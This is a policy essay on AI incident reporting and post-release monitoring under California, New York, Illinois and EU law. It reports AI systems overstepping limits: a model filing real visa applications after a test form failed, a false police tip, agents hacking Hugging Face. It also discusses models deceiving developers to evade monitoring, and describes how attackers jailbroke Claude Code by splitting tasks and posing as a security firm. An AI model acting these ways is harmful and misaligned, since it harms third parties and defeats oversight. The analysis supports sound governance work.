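An incident-reporting rule requires a company to tell an authority when something goes wrong, so that the authority can limit the harm and other companies can avoid the same failure. Biden's order put no such duty on frontier developers. Dixon and Frase (2024) called for a reporting rule in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published within five months of the signing. They found that China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed guidelines on mandatory reporting, while the United States had no significant initiative. They wanted to combine mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones, and with reports from journalists, watchdog groups and the public, which only two organisations were then collecting.

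### Models from other industries

The proposals drew on industries that had been reporting failures for decades. In American aviation, operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. Pilots and others can also report close calls to a confidential system that NASA runs. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

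Drug manufacturers have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a serious and unexpected side effect, and doctors and patients can report side effects too. A 2022 act of Congress directed a federal agency to write rules giving operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major cyberattack. California's AI law also sets a deadline of 15 days, and New York's sets one of 72 hours.

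*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared nine safety-critical industries. It counts as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. According to the paper, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

Incident reporting entered American law through California. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group named incident reporting as a near-term priority, alongside transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 53 made these priorities law.

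### Steps of a working scheme

A reporting scheme has to settle six matters, and a weak choice at any of them can undo the others.

1. Define the event. A narrow definition limits reports to actual harm, and a wider one includes near misses. The definition must also settle whether events during training and testing count.
2. Start the clock. The deadline can run from the event itself, from the day the company discovers it, or from the day the company concludes that it meets the legal definition. The last option lets a slow internal review postpone the deadline.
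3. Name the recipient. A regulator can act on a report and punish the company, which may make the company guarded. An agency without that power may hear more but can do less.
4. Decide what stays confidential. A report may describe a security hole that nobody has yet repaired.
5. Investigate. Somebody has to establish the cause, and that is possible only if the developer has kept records of what the model did.
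6. Share the lessons. If the findings stay with one company and one agency, another developer can repeat the mistake.

### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written when the bill was close to final passage, lists the four kinds of event that qualify.

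The first kind of reportable incident is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". A theft alone is not reportable. If a thief copied the weights in January and a criminal used them in June to make a poison that injured someone, the developer would have to report the theft only after the injury, and only if it learned of the connection. The state would hear nothing in January, when the police would have the best chance of catching the thief.

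The second is harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from an incident of a listed type. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the exclusions, which cover information already public in a similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. The wording leaves open whether a smaller harm of a listed type would count. If it does not, the duty to report under this category begins only after a catastrophe has happened.

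The third is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". A model that escaped its test environment and ran on other people's computers for a month would not qualify if nobody was killed or injured.

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often build tests that tempt a model to lie or hide its actions, and the exclusion means that they do not have to tell the state every time a model does so. If a model deceived its monitors during an ordinary test of its coding ability, the deception could still be reportable, because that test was not designed to elicit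 it. The developer decides whether the deception showed a material increase in risk, and the definition does not cover a model that deceives only outsiders.

Lawmakers narrowed some categories to events "that actually result in harm" because of opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer that had lost control of a model and feared that someone would soon die would have no duty to report under the third category until someone was hurt. It would have to report earlier only if the event also fitted another category.

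The reporting section, available in full on the legal database CounselStack, requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a safety incident, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

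### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a wider definition of a safety incident in the RAISE Act of June 2025. It would have covered theft or escape of a model's weights, a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, even if no one was injured, as long as the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced this with a definition close to California's. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours, which Governor Hochul's office said starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

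Illinois also based its act on SB 53, including the concept of a critical safety incident. It adds an annual audit from 2028, which could reveal an event that the developer should have reported.

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and defines it by outcome. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
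- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no equivalent of California's $1 billion threshold, and it includes harm caused indirectly. It excludes near misses and deception without consequences. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the type of incident. It allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies out its own weights, although the act's definition does not name such breaches. The code is therefore the only one of these instruments with a specific deadline for reporting a theft of weights that has injured nobody. Companies that have not signed it are bound only by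 the act's general wording.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | The same, with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| California proposal, November 2026 | Critical safety incident | 48 hours | State government |
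| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State government |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | EU AI Office |

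Under the code, a developer that has reported an incident must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must then send a final report within 60 days.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a model acting on its own shuts down part of a hospital's network on 1 March 2027 and a patient dies. An engineer finds the model's role in the logs on 10 April, and on 20 April the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident. California's report would be due on 25 April if discovery means the engineer's finding, or on 5 May if it means the lawyers' conclusion. New York's would be due on 23 April. Under the European code, the developer would have until 20 April to report the death, and until 12 April to report the disruption if it was serious and irreversible. All of these dates are at least 40 days after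 the death, because no reporting period starts until the company notices what its model did.

### Voluntary disclosure in 2026

Developers had some voluntary arrangements before any American law required reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covered only national security and public safety, and it was unclear how the companies used it. It also let them inform one another without telling the government or the people affected.

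The incidents of 2026 tested how well companies disclose when the law does not require them to. In June, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September.

The best-documented case involves Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which the company had a model work on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in all. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) dates one of them to May and the other 19 to August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic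 told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day.

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

According to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, an article on the Polish radio website RMF24, Anthropic found the whole series of incidents at the end of September. At least 130 days therefore passed between the first visa application and the notice to the State Department, and Anthropic knew about the problem for only about the last two weeks. A 48-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by less than two weeks, while closer monitoring of the model during testing could have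 shortened it by months.

Neither state nor European law appears to have required Anthropic to report the visa applications, because they injured nobody, posed no catastrophic risk, and involved the model misleading a government department rather than its developer. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but a system that relies on voluntary disclosure gives the public no way to know what other companies have kept quiet. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank, points out that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators, and that mandatory schemes had revealed none of them.

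### Federal steps in October 2026

The White House responded quickly to the visa applications. Trump had just set up a Super Intelligence Force, named for the administration's preferred term for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October the force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation, warned that it would not tolerate late reports, and said it expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the declaration as the force's first "action".

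The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, Aydogan reports, although some headlines called the demand a mandate. Like Biden's order, the demand binds private companies only if the administration can cite a legal power behind it. Without one, a developer that ignored the demand could not be fined for failing to report, though it would risk displeasing the government and perhaps losing government contracts.

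At its first formal meeting, the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials (Stan, 2026). The force's 120-day deadline falls in February 2027.

The following day, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on incidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it affects no outsider. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system.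 The definition excludes behaviour caused by an attacker, for example one who hides instructions in material the model reads (a prompt injection).

The agencies separately define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. They offer channels for reporting both incidents and near misses. Developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

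Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the description fits. The federal definition is therefore closer to what went wrong in 2026 than any state law, but compliance is voluntary. California's reporting duty is enforceable but doesn't cover most of these events. A law that combined the federal definition with a state-style penalty would cover far more of them.

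### Proposals to widen California's law

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said in September that the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI had already reached a similar view of the law, and on 21 August it asked California to amend SB 53. It had disclosed the attack a month earlier, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

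According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" means the definition would cover some near misses, but it would not cover the visa applications, which the model sent through a public form, or the false tip to the police. It would also miss cases where a model got around its developer's own controls without reaching an outsider.

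OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. OpenAI (2025) warned the governor in a letter that inconsistent standards would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored state law. By 2026 it favoured what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, who followed the company's dealings over the bill, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He wrote that many policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release, so it helps for OpenAI to say so. Others saw self-interest, since OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for restraint, though that motive would not make the proposed change any less useful.

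OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the gap was still open when GovAI published its brief on 18 September. GovAI goes further than OpenAI, recommending mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and show that they had made them. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace actions back to the agents that took them.

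The European rules also have weaknesses in the later steps. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI notes that the rules don't require an independent external investigation or regular sharing of lessons among developers.

In November, California's expert group recommended wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, CalMatters reported. The group also proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help reveal incidents that a company has decided not to report. Lawmakers had removed protection for contractors from SB 53 in 2025. According to UA.News, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after any emergency shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

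If the legislature shortened the deadline but kept the definition, the state would learn sooner about the rare events that already qualify, but it would still not learn about most of what went wrong in 2026. Dropping the injury requirement would therefore do much more to close this gap than shortening the deadline.

Even a wider reporting duty on frontier developers would not cover some risks. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment that showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. The worm changed its strategy as it moved from device to device. The developer of an openly published model may never learn about such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents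 with models below its threshold and relies on the public to report incidents that developers do not see.

### Objections and replies

Opponents worry that a broad definition would flood the authorities with reports. AI models make mistakes constantly, and an office that received thousands of trivial reports might overlook an important one. The risk is real, but there is little evidence of it so far. The Governor of California counted "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and a small office could read that many reports.

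A legislature could also adopt two levels, as aviation has done, with mandatory reports for serious events and a voluntary channel for close calls. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices for this reason. Someone must still sort the reports, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists this triage among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. SB 53 requires officials to review only the developers' reports, so a busy office could leave the public's reports unread, and those may describe events that developers missed or chose not to mention.

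Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a detailed report could help an attacker or expose trade secrets. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, it must also publish an annual report of anonymized, combined information.

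These rules protect developers well but give outsiders little information. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a summary vague enough to hide which company was involved may also leave out what went wrong. Officials could instead send technical findings to other developers confidentially, once the original developer has fixed the fault. This would address most of the concern about secrecy while letting competitors learn from the failure, and it is compatible with GovAI's proposal to share lessons across the industry.

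The most serious objection is that companies will not write honest reports that could be used against them. A good report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find the same facts valuable. The fear is reasonable, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

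*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability arising from its participation in the scheme. GovAI would test the idea in a pilot. If the protection were too generous, a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting an incident. Under a narrower version based on aviation, the regulator would waive its own penalty for an unintentional violation that the company reported promptly, but victims would keep their right to sue. This would do little to reassure a company that fears lawsuits more than fines. IAPS also wants sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that companies also risk a penalty for staying silent.

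Finally, companies object to duplicate regimes. A single incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, each with its own definition and deadline, while engineers are still trying to contain it. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal scheme instead, in which case a breach of the federal rule would count as a breach of California's law. However, no binding federal rule exists yet, and October's voluntary practices contain no duty that could replace California's.

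Filing a report takes little work, at least in California, where the report has four elements. Monitoring models closely enough to detect incidents is the larger burden. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told the magazine that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. Legislatures could reduce the burden by accepting one common form in every state and limiting the most expensive monitoring duties to the largest developers. Companies would still have to pay for some monitoring, because they cannot report incidents they have not detected.

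## Monitoring models after release

Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how people use a released model, what harm it causes and how its abilities change. Incident reporting depends on this monitoring, which Biden's order endorsed but did not require of any frontier developer.

### Why tests before release are not enough

A developer tests a model for weeks or months with a limited number of people, and then millions start using it. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every million conversations. A red team that runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure, but a service that handles 100 million conversations every day will produce it about 100 times in that day.

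A model's abilities change after release. The developer may train it further, connect it to a web browser, or let it use more computing power on each answer, which usually improves its results on hard problems. Customers build it into products that the developer never tested. Users discover and share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Testers can also underestimate a model from the start, because getting its best performance takes skill, and others may find better methods later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and gives this as a reason to track the harms that occur in practice.

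### What monitoring consists of

Most monitoring starts with usage logs. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of the prompts, the answers and any actions the model took through other software. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scan the record for signs of misuse. Employees review what the classifiers flag, and the company can then warn the user, close the account or call the police. The logs are incomplete because some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer does not keep their data.

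Re-testing means repeating the tests for dangerous abilities after a model changes, because the old results may no longer hold. It can also be worth doing when the model hasn't changed but testers have learned better methods.

Other information has to come from outside the company. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a model in their own products or work, can report what went wrong. Members of the public can complain, and researchers can test the model independently. Researchers learn most if they can also test a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if a jailbreak succeeded.

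Developers, the organizations that build on their models, and governments each have information the others lack. If a hospital's app gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital has the patient's record, while the developer may have only an ordinary-looking exchange about medicine. A developer also can't see what its users do with a competitor's model. A criminal could choose targets with one company's model and write the attack code with another's, and the logs at both companies might look harmless. Officials can combine reports from several companies with police files and intelligence, and they may know whether someone who asks a chatbot about shotguns owns one. But they normally can't see the conversation unless the company or a court provides it.

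### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions.

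The attackers got past the safeguards by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and telling the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. A pre-release test of whether the model refuses to attack a bank would probably have missed this, because nobody explicitly asked it to attack one. The pattern appeared only in the usage data. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. Some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check its claims.

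Monitoring limited this campaign, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. No American frontier AI law required Anthropic to look for the campaign or disclose it. SB 53 took effect seven weeks after the announcement and probably would not have required a report anyway, because the campaign was not known to have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

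On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its abuse-detection systems had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), and the company had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It decided not to because the account did not meet its threshold, which The Standard quotes as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

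After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that chats on her first account had included discussion of attacking a well-known shopping mall. It also reported that the chatbot had told her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and, on a second account, had advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* treats these details as allegations, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

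OpenAI does not appear to have had a legal duty to tell anyone. American courts have required therapists to warn people whom a patient credibly threatens, but Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, said in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that a chatbot does not have the same "special relationship" with its users. SB 53 was not yet in force when OpenAI closed the account, and it would not have applied anyway, because advice about guns is not among the dangers it lists. The casualties also fell below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, even by The Standard's count of eight killed and 27 injured, the higher of the published counts.

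OpenAI's detection therefore worked eight months before the attack, but the company failed in how it responded. It set its own threshold for referring accounts to the police, applied it in private and closed the account without stopping the person who used it. Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, reports that OpenAI told Canadian ministers it would refer the same account to the police under its revised protocol. He also cautions against assuming that one report would have prevented the attack. The police might have found too little to act on in June, although they would have known her name.

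Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, a proposed law on chatbot safety, on 10 June 2026, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). Ridder reports one advocate's view that its effect will depend heavily on the details. The bill was not yet law at the end of September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). It would make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful content and adopt crisis protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. Bruno adds that they would have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, and that a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee them. These duties would make it easier to examine a company's threshold for calling the police, but the bill as both describe it still appears to leave that decision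 with the company.

### What European law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, one of the act's two monitoring regimes, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must have a written monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the act's requirements and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

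The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, nevertheless lists Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain products already under EU safety law. Companies currently have little official help with the monitoring plan. The Commission was originally due to adopt a binding template by February 2026, but now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

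The act does not class a general-purpose model as a high-risk system just because it is powerful, but it places separate duties on developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties. Signatories must monitor their models after release for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. The code lists 11 possible methods, including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, searches of known malware and public forums, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. Signatories must take the list into account but can choose among the methods, so the code does not strictly require them to scan conversations. It does require a company that builds its own model into a product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, to monitor the model there too.

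The code's re-testing rule is more exact. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that its original case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new kinds of use, near misses or better testing methods. If the signatory caused the change deliberately, it must finish a full new risk assessment before the changed model reaches the market. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a stronger model is less than a month away, or the current model is no riskier than one already judged safe. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must take whatever steps are necessary, which can include withdrawing the model.

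The code gives researchers more access and protection than any American law. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model, to its written reasoning if it has any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. They do not have to provide this access for a model that is as safe as one already assessed.

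### What American law requires

None of the three state frontier laws expressly requires a developer to look for misuse of a released model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) states that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI after release, but developers have to report an incident only once they discover it, and the act does not require them to search for incidents.

SB 53 applies again when a frontier developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. By the time of release, the developer must publish a new transparency report covering matters such as the intended uses, the restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. But each large developer decides in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely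 with California* describes New York's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording and requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. New York has one advantage because its new state office can adopt rules to implement the law, as IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes. The office might use that power to define a substantial modification.

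Suppose a large developer releases a model in March 2027, gives it a web browser in July, and learns in September that a customer has connected it to the controls of a water plant. Under the European code, the developer would probably need to complete a full assessment before releasing the browser in July, and to update its report within a reasonable time after learning about the water plant. In California, adding the browser would require a new transparency report only if it counted as a substantial modification under the developer's own framework. The water plant connection would not require one, because the developer would not be releasing anything.

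The state laws create one indirect duty to monitor released models, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to scan usage for weapons research, the Attorney General can sue when the scanning stops, but the laws require little monitoring from a developer that hasn't promised much.

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code is a narrower precedent. It requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know of, but not to search for it. No comparable federal rule requires them to report a user who appears to be planning a shooting or a cyberattack.

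| Measure | Must the company watch for misuse? | Must it re-test after a change? | Whom must it tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | It must monitor performance for the system's lifetime | It must check continued compliance | Authorities, about serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | It must monitor risks, by methods it chooses | Yes, if the change undermines its safety case | AI Office, through updated reports and serious-incident reports |
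| California, New York and Illinois | Only as far as a large developer's framework promises | A new transparency report if "substantially modified"; any re-testing depends on the framework | State officials, about critical safety incidents |
| US section 2258A | No | No | A national clearinghouse, about known child sexual abuse material |

### Models with published weights

Almost all of this assumes that the developer runs the model itself. Once the developer publishes the weights, it has no logs to search and no accounts to close. Withdrawing the model, the code's remedy, also loses most of its effect because copies stay in circulation.

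SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a developer that releases a model this way must publish a transparency report once. If a stranger then retrains the model to write malware, the original developer has not released a modified version and does not have to publish another report. It is less clear whether the stranger becomes a frontier developer. The compute total includes later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording could cover someone who makes a small change to a very large model, though such a person is unlikely to publish a transparency report.

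Publishing a model's weights does help with one part of monitoring, because outside researchers can examine the model as closely as they like. The European code accepts a public download as a way of giving evaluators access. Developers and governments can also search for traces of the model in malware, code repositories and public forums, but these searches usually find misuse after it has spread and rarely identify the user.

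Developers can do more before they publish a model's weights. The code requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to remove them by retraining, to a degree that suits the way the company releases the model. It also suggests staged release, in which the company first offers the model only through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if at all. Staged release gives a developer some evidence about misuse while it can still decide not to publish the weights, and a legislature could require it without banning open models. A legislature could also place monitoring duties on the cloud companies that run open models for customers, but these would not cover anyone who owned enough chips to run the model privately.

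In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on this problem under Section 4.6 of Biden's order. The agency advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks itself by collecting evidence and preparing to act on it. This is sensible because developers cannot see how a model is used once its weights are public, but it depends on agencies having the staff and legal power to do it.

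### Privacy, false alarms and cost

The main objection to mandatory monitoring is that people tell chatbots private things. According to TechCentral.ie, the civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. The site also reports a concern that people will stop using chatbots for mental-health support if they fear the police may read what they write. The constitutional argument has some legal basis in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, yet a company that the law forces to search could count as a government agent, and a court might then exclude the evidence it found. Section 2258A avoids much of this difficulty because it requires companies to report but not to search.

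False alarms make monitoring difficult in practice. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told TechCentral.ie that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Suppose 100 users out of 100 million are planning an attack, and a classifier catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 people planning attacks and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, adds that biased training data could make a classifier wrongly flag members of minority groups disproportionately often.

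These figures are a strong argument against sending every flag to the police, which Bruno also opposes, but a weaker one against monitoring itself. A company can have people review the flags, and Barez thinks that a credible threat can show up in behaviour across several sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic were already scanning conversations although no law required it, so the lack of a rule gives their users little privacy, and the public cannot find out how the companies decide what to report. A rule could require a company to publish its threshold for reporting, tell users when it may share their conversations, and let an independent body review borderline cases without learning the user's identity. Much of the useful information about the risks that frontier laws address also concerns patterns across accounts, which a company can study without passing individual conversations to the state.

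Cost is a fair objection to a rule that covers too many companies. The chairs who led the drafting of the European safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and asked the Commission to update it or make it easier for providers to contest the classification. The extra cost is smaller for the largest developers, because they already keep logs and employ investigators. Authorities also need funding for staff to read the monitoring reports. In the same statement, the chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

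## Overseeing models used only inside the company

Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model within the company, for example to write code or run experiments, whether or not it later releases the model. Biden's order required companies to report on such models from the planning stage but set no rules for using them. Scanning customers' conversations for misuse does not cover internal use, because the users are the company's employees and, increasingly, other AI systems.

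### Why a model can be dangerous before release

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argued for governing internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) starts from the premise that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first.

A company may run its internal models with fewer safeguards than the ones it releases to the public. A released chatbot refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but researchers often want a "helpful-only" version that complies with everything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic used such a version of its Mythos Preview model to measure how much it helped people with virology protocols. The trial had a safety purpose, but it shows that unrestricted versions of the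 most capable models exist inside companies.

Internal models can also do more than public chatbots, which cannot run code on their developers' servers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe research systems that may read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. In RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare this access to a company insider's and warn that someone who compromised such a system could subtly influence its successors.

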